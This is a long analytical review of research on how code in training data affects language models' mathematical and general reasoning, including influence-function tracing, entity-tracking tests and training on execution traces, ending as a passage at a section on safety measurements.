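DeepSeek's results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues partly because code replaced different data in the two experiments. In DeepSeek's two-stage comparison, code replaced general text, and the amount of mathematics stayed at 150 billion tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, code replaced some of every other kind of data, including mathematics. Code may be more useful than general text for learning mathematics but less useful than mathematics itself, in which case both results would be right.

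The budget doesn't explain the mixed run's result, though. That model trained on as much mathematics as the one trained on mathematics alone, plus 400 billion tokens of code, and still did worse on both tests without Python. This is the closest either paper comes to evidence that code can interfere with mathematics directly. Shao and colleagues conjecture that a model with 1.3 billion parameters lacks the capacity to absorb both at once. If so, the problem should fade in larger models. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' dense models, the loss on MATH500 was larger at five billion parameters than at one billion, although displaced mathematics may explain that.

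The order of the data seems to matter more than either of these. The second and fourth models in the table trained on the same amounts of code and mathematics, but the second took them in sequence and the fourth took them mixed together. The second scored 4.3 points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH. Those are the largest differences between any two of the four models on these tests, and the gap on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Finishing on mathematics gave the second model 150 billion tokens of mathematics alone just before the test. However, its HumanEval score fell from 25.0 to 12.2 percent during that stage, while the mixed model reached 29.3. Zhao and colleagues appear to have mixed their domains throughout training, as in DeepSeek's fourth run, and their results agree in direction with that run's.

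The most relevant data should not always come last. When Huang and colleagues kept the total number of reasoning examples fixed but introduced them later, prediction error on GSM8K rose steadily, from 1.744 with the examples present throughout training to 2.411 with all of them in the final fifth. Their pool was so small that the model given the examples latest trained only on repeated examples at the end, whereas DeepSeek made fewer than two passes over its 89-billion-token corpus of mathematical web pages.

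The definition of code may also contribute, but neither study can show how much. Shao and colleagues do not break down their 400 billion code tokens, which could include the kinds of comments, documentation and notebooks that Zhao and colleagues removed or moved out of the code domain. Repeating DeepSeek's two-stage experiment with comment-free programs in one run and code-text documents in another would test the definition's effect directly, since every model would finish training on the same mathematics.

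## Fine-tuning on altered code: which features carry the benefit

Zhao and colleagues removed whole programs from the training data. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the programs and disrupted one feature at a time to see which features matter. They used fine-tuning because pretraining a new model on every altered version would take too much compute. They ran 3,331 experiments on models from five families (Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2), nearly all with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

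These models had already seen code in pretraining. Fine-tuning added less than half a billion tokens (two passes over 120,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each), while pretraining can run to trillions. The experiments therefore show which kinds of code help when added late to a model already trained on code, but they can't establish which features would help a model that had never seen any.

### One function in several forms

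To build the code set, the researchers collected programming problems from public datasets and dropped those tied to a particular language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote solutions in ten languages. A second set of 120,000 examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers, without its coding questions. The two sets, which Waheed and colleagues call parallel, match only in size because their questions differ. The altered versions of the code set match much more closely because they all answer the same questions.

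A short invented function shows what the alterations do:

```
# Add up the even numbers
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The table gives the altered form of the loop, or of the comment where only comments change.

| Alteration | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace removed | `forninnumbers:ifn%2==0:total+=n` | Structural |
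| Pseudocode | `FOR EACH number IF it is even THEN add it to total` | Structural |
| Flowchart | `[Take next number] --> {Even?} --> [Add to total]` | Structural |
| Numbered prose steps | 3. Go through the numbers in order. 4. Whenever one is even, add it to the total. | Structural |
| Invented language | `vorn q ek numbra: zil q % 2 == 0: tolva += q` | Structural |
| Variables renamed | `for var_3 in var_1: if var_3 % 2 == 0: var_2 += var_3` | Semantic |
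| Keywords replaced by nonsense | `quux n baz numbers: foo n % 2 == 0: total += n` | Semantic |
| Comments shuffled | `# Close the network connection` | Semantic |
| Misleading comments | `# Bakes the numbers at 200 degrees` | Semantic |

One version of shuffling moved comments around within a program, and the other took them from other programs. Three more semantic alterations removed the comments, improved them, or replaced keywords with real words from other human languages. GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting that a fixed rule could not, such as writing the pseudocode, flowcharts and misleading comments.

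### Code against natural language

Before altering the data, Waheed and colleagues compared four conditions: no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on code, natural language, or an equal mixture of the two. Fine-tuning on code or the mixture gave the best results on 64 percent of natural-language tasks, 86 percent of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and all code-generation tasks.

Two of the four conditions contain code, so one of them would come first half the time even if fine-tuning made no difference. The percentages fit 9 of the 14 models tested on natural-language tasks and 12 on mathematics. If each model had a 50 percent chance of favoring code, nine or more would do so about one time in five, and twelve or more less than one time in a hundred. The 50 percent baseline may be too low, because a model with no fine-tuning may be less likely to come first. If it never did, code or the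 mixture would come first two times in three by chance, slightly more often than the 64 percent on natural-language tasks. The evidence for a benefit on those tasks is therefore very weak, while the evidence on mathematics is stronger.

The gains in mathematics may also be large for some models. An unofficial summary of *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* on the website Paper Notes lists the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as scoring 55.3 percent in mathematics without fine-tuning, 66.1 after fine-tuning on natural language, 74.5 after code and 58.4 after a mixture of the two. Oddly, the mixture did worse than either one alone. If the benefit were proportional to the amount of code, the mixture should have scored between them.

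Differences in the questions could explain part of code's lead. The code set includes programming competition problems, which often involve mathematics, and nobody matched the natural-language questions to them for subject or difficulty. Comparing the altered versions with one another avoids this problem.

### Damage to structure and damage to meaning

Nearly every alteration lowered scores compared with fine-tuning on the original code. On average, structural alterations lowered scores more than semantic ones, especially on mathematics and code, and the gap was wider in larger models. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the structural properties of code are critical.

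The more detailed results don't fit this conclusion well. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as structural alterations because they discard the programming language's syntax, yet they often matched or beat the original code on tasks other than writing programs. Numbered prose steps generally did worst. Because the structural average combines some of the most successful versions with the least successful one, it is a poor guide to the effect of damaging a program's structure in a particular way.

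The structural and semantic alterations also differ in how much of the answer they change. Five of the eight semantic alterations affect only the comments, so the program still runs, and one of those five improves the comments. GPT-4o-mini was told to supply code without explanation, and its original answers often had few comments, so shuffling or deleting them changed little. The structural alterations rewrote or reformatted the entire answer. A fair comparison of structure with meaning would require damaging each to a similar degree.

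Some of the sorting looks arbitrary as well. The invented language counts as a structural change and replacing keywords with nonsense counts as a semantic one, although both change only words and keep the original indentation and order. Moving the invented language to the semantic category could change the averages without any change in the models.

The drops in code generation performance are the least informative about reasoning. A model that has learned to answer a request for Python with a flowchart will be worse at writing Python, regardless of any change in its reasoning. Mathematics is a better test because its answers don't have to be programs.

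Misleading comments and most other changes that make code hard for people to read did little harm. Models fine-tuned on the least readable versions often did as well as those fine-tuned on a middle group, or better. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models learn from regular patterns that survive in the noise. But the middle group has only three members (code without whitespace, without comments, or with renamed variables), so one bad result could lower its average considerably. A misleading comment also leaves the program itself correct, so a model that learned to read code in pretraining can learn from the program and ignore the comment, which a model without that background might not be able to do.

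### Which kind of structure?

"Structure" can mean the procedure (the order of the steps and the conditions that control them) or the way it is displayed, through indentation, brackets or arrows. Numbered prose steps keep almost all of the procedure, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to preserve the program's logic and order. If the benefit came from the procedure alone, these steps should have done about as well as pseudocode.

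The pattern fits a narrower explanation, that models benefit from a compact notation that shows loops and branches, even if it isn't a real programming language. Pseudocode and flowcharts do this with far fewer tokens than the original code. The explanation would also fit the results for the mathematical documents that Zhao and colleagues called cognitive scaffolds, which differed from other mathematics most in their indentation.

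The effect of removing whitespace seems to support this explanation, but the test changes more than the layout. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so removing it also removes part of the procedure. Removing whitespace also runs words together, as in "forninnumbers", which produces tokens that will be rare in the pretraining data. A cleaner test would remove only the indentation from Java or C code, where braces still mark the loops, and keep the spaces between words.

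Reasoning in code instead of prose can make almost no difference to how well a model answers a question. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had models solve 40 kinds of algorithmic problem in prose, or by writing a program and working through it themselves. The program version scored only 0.15 percentage points higher. When a computer ran the program instead, the score was 31.6 points above prose. These results don't support the idea that code is a better language to reason in, though it may still be useful as training data.

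Studies of pretraining offer some independent evidence that structure carries the benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained small models briefly on abstract exercises before training them on ordinary data. Exercises on sets improved later prediction of both Wikipedia text and uncommented Java, while sorting exercises helped only with the Wikipedia text. These exercises have no subject matter, so their benefit must come from form or procedure. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) reviews such work and describes the usual benefit as efficiency. In one case, a model with one billion parameters needed 33 percent fewer tokens to reach the same prediction error. Such a saving in training does not necessarily make the finished model reason better.

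In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how much structure the code had instead of damaging it. One of their measures was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The function above scores 3: one to start with, one for the loop and one for the condition. They fine-tuned six models on sets of 8,087 examples, sorted into five levels of complexity, and on a control set that mixed the levels. On average, models fine-tuned on code of medium complexity were best at reasoning.

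In 20 of 24 comparisons, at least one of the five restricted sets beat the mixed set, and Twist and colleagues take this as evidence for choosing code by its complexity. But if all six sets were equally good, we would still expect a restricted set to be the best in five of every six comparisons, or 20 of 24, so the count is no evidence that complexity matters. Complexity may well matter for particular models, but the pattern differed between them. Llama models tended to get worse as complexity rose, and Mistral did best on either very simple or very complex code.

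### Differences between programming languages

Waheed and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one programming language at a time, with about 12,000 examples each. They sorted the ten languages into three groups according to how much detail a programmer has to spell out:

- Scripting languages: Python, PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript.
- Intermediate languages: Java and C#.
- Lower-level languages: C, C++, Rust and Go.

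The differences between groups were small overall. On mathematics, the scripting languages consistently did worse than the other two groups, and Java and Rust often ranked near the top. Python often led on natural-language tasks, which the researchers attribute to its resemblance to English. They suspect that the extra detail in languages such as Rust helps with mathematics. For example, a Rust function must declare the type of every input, which is optional in Python.

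With ten languages compared, one has to come first on each test, and small differences in rank are easy to overinterpret. The comparisons also cover only three of the five model families. The mathematics result is more convincing than any individual ranking because it appears across whole groups, but it gives a developer little reason to prefer Rust to Python in a general training set.

Fine-tuning on any single programming language made models better at writing code, and fine-tuning on all ten helped more. Waheed and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the variety of languages, but the full set was also ten times as large. A fair test would spread 12,000 examples, the size of one single-language set, across all ten languages.

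Pretraining evidence on this question is scarce. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, trained models from scratch on ten programming languages and three collections of ordinary text, then gave them two logic tests that require no knowledge of the world. Nearly all the models trained on code did better than those trained on text, so on such tests the choice between code and prose seems to matter more than the choice of programming language. Performance also depended on how deeply nested the training code was.

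### GPT-4o-mini as author and grader

The mathematics and natural-language tests have fixed answers. For code generation, Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the programs instead of running them, because their small models often produced code that would not execute. GPT-4o-mini used a reference solution and test cases to write a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, then graded the answers against it. It had also produced the training solutions and many of the alterations.

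Models used as graders can favour their own "students", meaning models trained on their output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. The judges clearly favoured their own students in four of six pairings, while the two pairings of GPT-4o with Llama showed almost no bias. Further tests found the strongest bias towards the smallest students. This bias could exaggerate the lead of code over natural language in code generation, although code training would almost certainly have led without it.

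Graders also react to the features that the experiment altered. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added comments or renamed variables without changing what the programs did. A comment describing the wrong task made graders more likely to reject a correct program, and shifted GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points on average. Meaningless variable names usually made graders more lenient. A model fine-tuned on misleading comments will probably write some of its own, so its score could fall even if its programs were just as good. The marking schemes may have reduced this effect, since Moon and colleagues gave their graders no reference solutions.

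Newer graders can also be unreliable. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on hardware designs, in which the models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs. Running the programs and giving partial credit for each test passed would have avoided most of these problems.

### From structured exercises to programming

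If code is useful because of its structure, structured exercises that aren't code might also help a model learn to program. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) tested this by pretraining small mixture-of-experts models that use about 180 million parameters per token. General Python files made up 70 percent of the data, and Rubin varied the other 30 percent.

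One source for this varied slice was OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming requests with solutions, which closely resembles the final test. Another was a suite of twelve synthetic tasks, such as predicting what a tiny program will print, finding a path through a maze or applying a rule that rewrites a string. After pretraining, every model had the same brief fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct. The final test was HumanEval's 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts passed.

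| Varied 30 percent of the data | Solved | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| More general Python (baseline) | 16.5% | 27 |
| Synthetic tasks only | 15.9% | 26 |
| 75% synthetic, 25% OpenCodeInstruct | 18.9% | 31 |
| 50% synthetic, 50% OpenCodeInstruct | 20.7% | 34 |
| 25% synthetic, 75% OpenCodeInstruct | 22.6% | 37 |
| OpenCodeInstruct only | 19.5% | 32 |

The synthetic tasks helped most when they made up a quarter of the slice, or 7.5 percent of all the training data. When they filled the whole slice, the score was one problem below the baseline. That is effectively a tie, and a fairly good result given that the tasks had replaced 30 percent of the Python.

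The best mixture solved five more problems than OpenCodeInstruct alone. That lead could be due to chance, since a six-problem lead over the baseline elsewhere in the study had a 95 percent interval of −0.6 to +7.9 percentage points, which includes zero. The best mixture's advantage was clearer when Rubin allowed five attempts instead of twenty. OpenCodeInstruct also had an advantage over the synthetic tasks because the fine-tuning used the same examples.

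For ten of the twelve synthetic tasks, prediction error fell further in runs that included more of the task, although only six of the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This improvement was a poor predictor of what would help with programming. Rubin tried an automatic scheduler that gives more training time to whichever data is predicted to reduce prediction error soonest. In all three runs where its choice of sources was unrestricted, the scheduler cut OpenCodeInstruct to below 5 percent of the slice early on, and the models' final scores were 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than those of models trained on the corresponding fixed mixtures.

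## Tracing answers to training documents, and keeping track of changing objects

The experiments so far changed the training data and then measured what the resulting models could do. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead started from the answers of finished models and estimated which training documents had made those answers likely. For mathematics questions, code appeared among the influential documents about twice as often as chance would predict, and question-and-answer pages appeared far more often than that. Other researchers have looked for a particular skill that code might teach, such as keeping track of things that change.

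### Estimating the influence of one document

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the outcome from the finished model, by calculating how the probability of an answer would respond if training had given the document slightly more weight:

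influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ is the model's parameters.
- f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer.
- L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, which is high when the model predicts the document badly.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which f or L changes as that parameter rises. The raised T turns the first list on its side, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
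- H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the total training loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimate in directions where the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and raising it increases f at a rate of 2 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. The score is positive because raising the parameter both helps the model predict the document and makes the answer more likely. A negative score means that more weight on the document would make the answer less likely.

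For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so the calculation needs drastic approximations:

- The formula describes a tiny change in weight and assumes that larger changes follow the same straight line.
- Ruis and colleagues estimated H from 100,000 documents and treated the model's layers as independent of one another.
- They included only the feed-forward layers and held attention fixed.
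- They compressed the gradients for the questions to fit them in memory.
- They left out fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

The researchers checked the method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. In one check, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 57 percent when they removed examples at random and 38 percent when they removed those with the highest influence scores, so the scores do identify examples that matter, at least in fine-tuning. No one has run the same check on pretraining data, which would take far more computation.

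### The documents behind slopes and sums

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Even with the approximations, ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems, of types that the model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91.

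One question asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The highly influential documents for slope questions included a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Its central step is

m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1)

With the numbers from the question, this gives (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / −19 = −1. The function contains the procedure but not the answer, so the model could not have copied the answer from it. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller model.

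Among the 500 most influential documents, the researchers found the answer to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, they found a full answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although some intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the sample.

Documents also tended to have similar influence on questions that need the same procedure. If a document made one slope answer more likely, it tended to do the same for other slope answers. Influence was mostly uncorrelated between factual questions, and between slope questions and equation questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would reach the significance level they emphasise (p-values below 0.00000004), so their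 control questions are better support. These look like the reasoning questions but require no calculation. For example, one states that a line's slope is −22 and then asks for the slope. The control questions mostly showed no correlation.

The evidence about code is harder to interpret. StackExchange pages were much more common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions than in the training data, by a factor of 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger. Other code was about twice as common as expected across much of the top of the ranking. The strongest signal therefore comes from pages that mix explanation with code or formulas. This fits Zhao and colleagues' emphasis on such documents better than it fits a general benefit from source files.

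Code and StackExchange were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Some code apparently helps and some hurts, and the counts don't show which effect is larger. Both sources were over-represented for the control questions as well, so their influence may come partly from the look of the text, such as numbers and step-by-step formatting. The scores measure what made the wording of a whole answer likely, including any mistakes in it. In the slope example, the smaller model's ratio was already −1, but it went through a confused step of proposing to multiply the ratio by −1 before it reached −1 as its answer.

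*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites this research as showing that code in pretraining "plays a critical role" in mathematical reasoning, but the method cannot show that. It ranks a sample of documents by the estimated effect of small changes in their weight in training, and Ruis and colleagues did not train a model without code. A model that had never seen the JavaScript function might have learned the same procedure from a textbook.

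Kou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 programming examples, then used influence functions to rank the examples by their influence on correct answers to GSM8K word problems. Most of the top examples were mathematical, but many programming examples also scored fairly high. The researchers considered only positive influence, so their results can't show the net effect of the code.

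A follow-up experiment trained another model on data in which hard mathematics problems replaced easy ones and easy programming tasks replaced hard ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 10 to 20 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiment changed both kinds of data at once, and both versions of the data contained code, so the result is weak evidence about what code contributes.

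### Boxes, objects and variables

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested a more specific idea. Entity tracking means following how things and their relationships change over a text. A reader of a recipe does this in order to know that the eggs are now in the batter. In their test, a model reads what seven boxes contain, then up to twelve changes, and has to state the final contents of every box. A smaller invented example has two boxes:

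Box 0 contains the key. Box 1 contains the map and the coin. Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 0. Remove the key from Box 0.

Box 0 now contains the coin and Box 1 contains the map. The same events could be a program:

```
box0 = {"key"}
box1 = {"map", "coin"}
box1.remove("coin")
box0.add("coin")
box0.remove("key")
print(box0)          # {'coin'}
```

To predict the output, one has to know what `box0` holds after each line. Code requires this kind of tracking constantly, while prose requires it less often because a writer can restate where things are. For this reason, Kim and Schuster suggested in earlier work that code gives a stronger training signal for the skill.

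Kim and colleagues compared existing models with versions that had further training on code:

| Base model and code version | Effect on boxes whose contents changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Consistent gains |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | Consistent gains |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion | Small gain, with both models no better than guessing |
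| Gemma and CodeGemma, 8 billion | Small gain, with both no better than guessing after more than two changes |

The guessing baseline chooses up to three objects at random from those mentioned together with the box. Kim and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across model families and sizes, but that is too strong for the last two rows. The best model overall, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, was right for 64.9 percent of the boxes whose contents had changed.

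Counting only boxes that changed is essential, because a model can get the others right by copying the first description. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 97.9 percent on unchanged boxes and 4.3 percent on the rest.

Training on mathematics helped much less. A version of that Llama model tuned on arithmetic scored 5.9 percent on the changed boxes, and neither it nor the original beat guessing. A version of Mistral tuned on mathematical solutions usually did worse than the original. Llemma, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9 percent at 34 billion parameters, compared with 45.5 percent for Code Llama.

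These comparisons don't establish that code is better than mathematics for tracking. Kim and colleagues report 500 billion tokens of extra code for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. The Mistral model had only 1.5 gigabytes of mathematics data, probably less than half a billion tokens. DeepSeek-Math had 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it and Llemma both started from code models, which may already have gained whatever benefit structured data provides.

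The comparison with the base models has the same weakness, because each code model had more training than its base and was not compared with a model given the same amount of extra training on prose. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which adding code to the pretraining data improved scores on bAbI, a set of short artificial stories about people and objects. This is more direct evidence that code helps, although bAbI is a simpler test.

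### Stories instead of boxes

The boxes task reads like a program, so training on code might help models with its format more than with tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories instead. In a typical story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. The researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation where she later takes the wallet from the box than to one where she takes it from the bag.

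People chose correctly 79.3 percent of the time. The accuracy of the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language, rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. Earlier studies using the boxes task had found robust tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters that were trained on very large amounts of code.

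The story task is much easier, however. A random choice is right half the time, while the boxes task requires a complete list of contents. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence to mention the object also says or implies where it ends up, so a model can succeed by finding that sentence, without combining several changes.

Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of code, because all their models were trained on some. Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on Dolma with and without its code. These would allow a direct test, since the larger ones are big enough to handle the stories.

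Models that do well on the boxes task may not process the changes in order, as a computer runs a program. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues, including Kim and Schuster, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the boxes from the internal activity of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama just before it answered. Probes for the contents of the box in question were nearly 90 percent accurate, but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30 percent, with chance at about 12 percent. They also found no sign that the model worked through the changes one after another in successive layers.

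The model seems to gather the relevant objects from the text all at once, after the question specifies a box. When an object is removed from a box, the model marks that object as a less likely answer. The mark applies to every box, not just the one that lost the object, and Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that they then confirmed. If code training improves tracking, it may do so by helping models find and combine earlier information, without teaching them to keep a running record.

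*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also attributes the benefit of its artificial bracket exercises to better retrieval. The exercises should help less if code in the main training data teaches the same skill, but they still raised average scores by at least 0.6 points at all three model sizes tested on a mixture with 12 percent code. Code at that share evidently doesn't supply everything the exercises do.

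### Training on what programs do when they run

Source files show instructions but seldom the values that variables take when the program runs. If code is useful because it teaches models to follow changing values, training on those values should help more directly. An execution trace records them. For a program that adds up the even numbers among 3, 4 and 6, a trace might be:

```
n = 3   total = 0
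n = 4   total = 4
n = 6   total = 10
```

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, collected traces from about 15,000 program runs and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, retell them in plain English ("3 is odd, so the total stays at 0"). They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different versions of the data and gave it seven tests of mathematics, reasoning, science and coding. The table shows three of the tests and the average of all seven, in percent:

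| Fine-tuning data | LiveBench mathematics | MATH500 | BBH | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 56.7 |
| Programs as solutions | 33.1 | 82.4 | 69.7 | 47.2 |
| Raw traces | 3.1 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| The larger model's own reasoning, without traces | 62.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 56.9 |
| Traces retold in English | 61.0 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 58.5 |

Training on raw traces greatly lowered some test scores, but the model probably kept its ability to reason. It scored 3.1 on one mathematics test and 84.8 on another, which it could not have done if it had lost its mathematical ability. It had more likely learned to answer in the wrong format, which lowers scores more on some tests than on others.

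The retold traces raised the average by 1.8 points, and nearly half of that came from BBH. On BBH, though, the larger model's reasoning helped just as much without any traces, so the benefit there seems to come from imitating a stronger model. Traces had a clearer advantage on coding, science and LiveBench's reasoning questions, where they beat the larger model's unaided reasoning by 3.6 to 5.2 points.

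The most direct result on tracking comes from a much larger project, *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million narrated program runs totalling 19 billion tokens. A language model wrote the narrations, and the researchers discarded those that failed checks against reference results. They then trained a Qwen 2.5 model on TracePile and afterwards on general instructions, and compared it with one trained only on the instructions.

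The model's score rose from 68.4 to 87.6 percent on a task about people who repeatedly swap objects. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 questions, on which this would be a gain of 48 correct answers, far more than chance would produce. Its score also rose from 72.0 to 82.0 percent on multi-step arithmetic and from 87.2 to 92.8 percent on puzzles about who is lying. The skill does transfer beyond programming, since none of these tasks involves it.

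The comparison leaves open whether it had to come from program runs. The model with traces had 19 billion tokens of extra training material, all of it worked reasoning in English. On some other tests, Chen and colleagues did substitute different data for the traces, using the code-specialised version of Qwen 2.5:

| Data used before general instructions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 45.0 |
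| Mathematics solved in code | 80.1 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics solved in words | 82.1 | 51.1 |
| General instructions from the web | 81.3 | 49.0 |
| TracePile | 80.8 | 50.8 |

Narrated program runs were no better than ordinary written solutions for mathematics, and were clearly better only for predicting the output of programs. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the object-swapping task, where it would have been most informative.

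Some of the largest gains also depend on whether the model is tested before or after instruction tuning. On RuleTaker, which tests deductions from rules stated in English, continued pretraining on TracePile raised Llama 3's score from 2.8 to 42.4 percent. When both models also had instruction tuning, the scores were 60.4 percent without the traces and 66.2 percent with them. Much of the first gain probably came from learning how to answer the questions.

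Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, went further in removing the appearance of programming by rewriting competitive programming problems as realistic story problems. They used values from program runs to write the solutions. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on this data raised its average on general reasoning from 58.9 to 61.6 percent. Fine-tuning on the original programming problems cut the model's BBH score from 76.0 to 43.9, although its score on the ARC science questions rose from 79.6 to 85.2.

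The general average reached 62.7 with reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends partly on intermediate values from the program runs. That average includes a test that Zhang and colleagues built with their own method. Without that test, the average is 62.5 for the original model, 65.2 after fine-tuning and 65.0 after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning brought no further gain on the independent tests of general reasoning. It did help with mathematics, where the average rose from 64.2 to 69.0, compared with 65.0 after fine-tuning.

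All of these models had trained on code before they were trained on traces, and the traces that helped were written in English. The results show that a model can learn useful reasoning from an explicit account of what a program does. They are much weaker evidence that it learns the same from source files, which don't include that account. *Procedural Pretraining* comes closer to testing the effect of procedures early in training. Its models did better on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy after starting with abstract exercises, but those exercises were not programs either.

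## Safety behaviour and the share of code in pretraining

Hardly anyone has measured how code in pretraining affects safety, although researchers have measured its effects on mathematics, commonsense reasoning and object tracking in many models. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied the share of code in pretraining and then tested whether models refuse harmful requests, produce abusive text or deceive people. In the closest experiment, from 2023, researchers removed code from a training corpus and saw almost no change in how much toxic text the models produced.

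### What the mixture experiments tested

Aryabumi and colleagues studied code in pretraining but acknowledge in their preprint that they "do not study its impact on safety". The other large mixture experiments did not study this either, although some of their tests are more closely related to safety than others.

| Study | Outcomes | Closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Reasoning, knowledge, programming, open-ended answers | SIQA (social situations), reported only within the reasoning average |
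| Petty and colleagues | New combinations of familiar words, BigBench | Some of the 204 BigBench tasks |
| Fan and colleagues | Commonsense, science, inference, word meaning | Whether confidence matches performance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics, programming, knowledge, commonsense | None |

BigBench includes tasks on social bias and truthfulness, but the only tasks Petty and colleagues discuss individually are about arithmetic, language and general knowledge, and their statistical test pools the rest. Cohere's open-ended prompts were ordinary requests, so they give little indication of how a model would respond to harmful requests.

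Fan and colleagues do report a measure called "alignment", but they use the word for the match between a model's confidence and its performance. This has some bearing on honesty, because a model with well-matched confidence can warn users when it is likely to be wrong. The score works like a correlation: near 1, confidence is a good guide to performance, and below 0 it is misleading. These are the scores for the one-billion-parameter models before fine-tuning:

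| Code share | Commonsense | Inference between sentences | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.21 | −0.32 | 0.83 |
| 35% | −0.18 | −0.64 | 0.81 |
| 45% | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

Fan and colleagues point out that the match between confidence and correctness improved on commonsense and inference between 25 and 45 percent code, even though accuracy fell. But on commonsense, confidence only went from slightly misleading to uninformative. On inference, the score got much worse before it improved, and the 240-million-parameter models showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.66 at 35 percent code and about 0.3 on either side. These swings look more like noise than an effect of code. Even a steady trend would not show that code was the cause, because the mixtures also differed in other ways.

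### Removing code from the Pile

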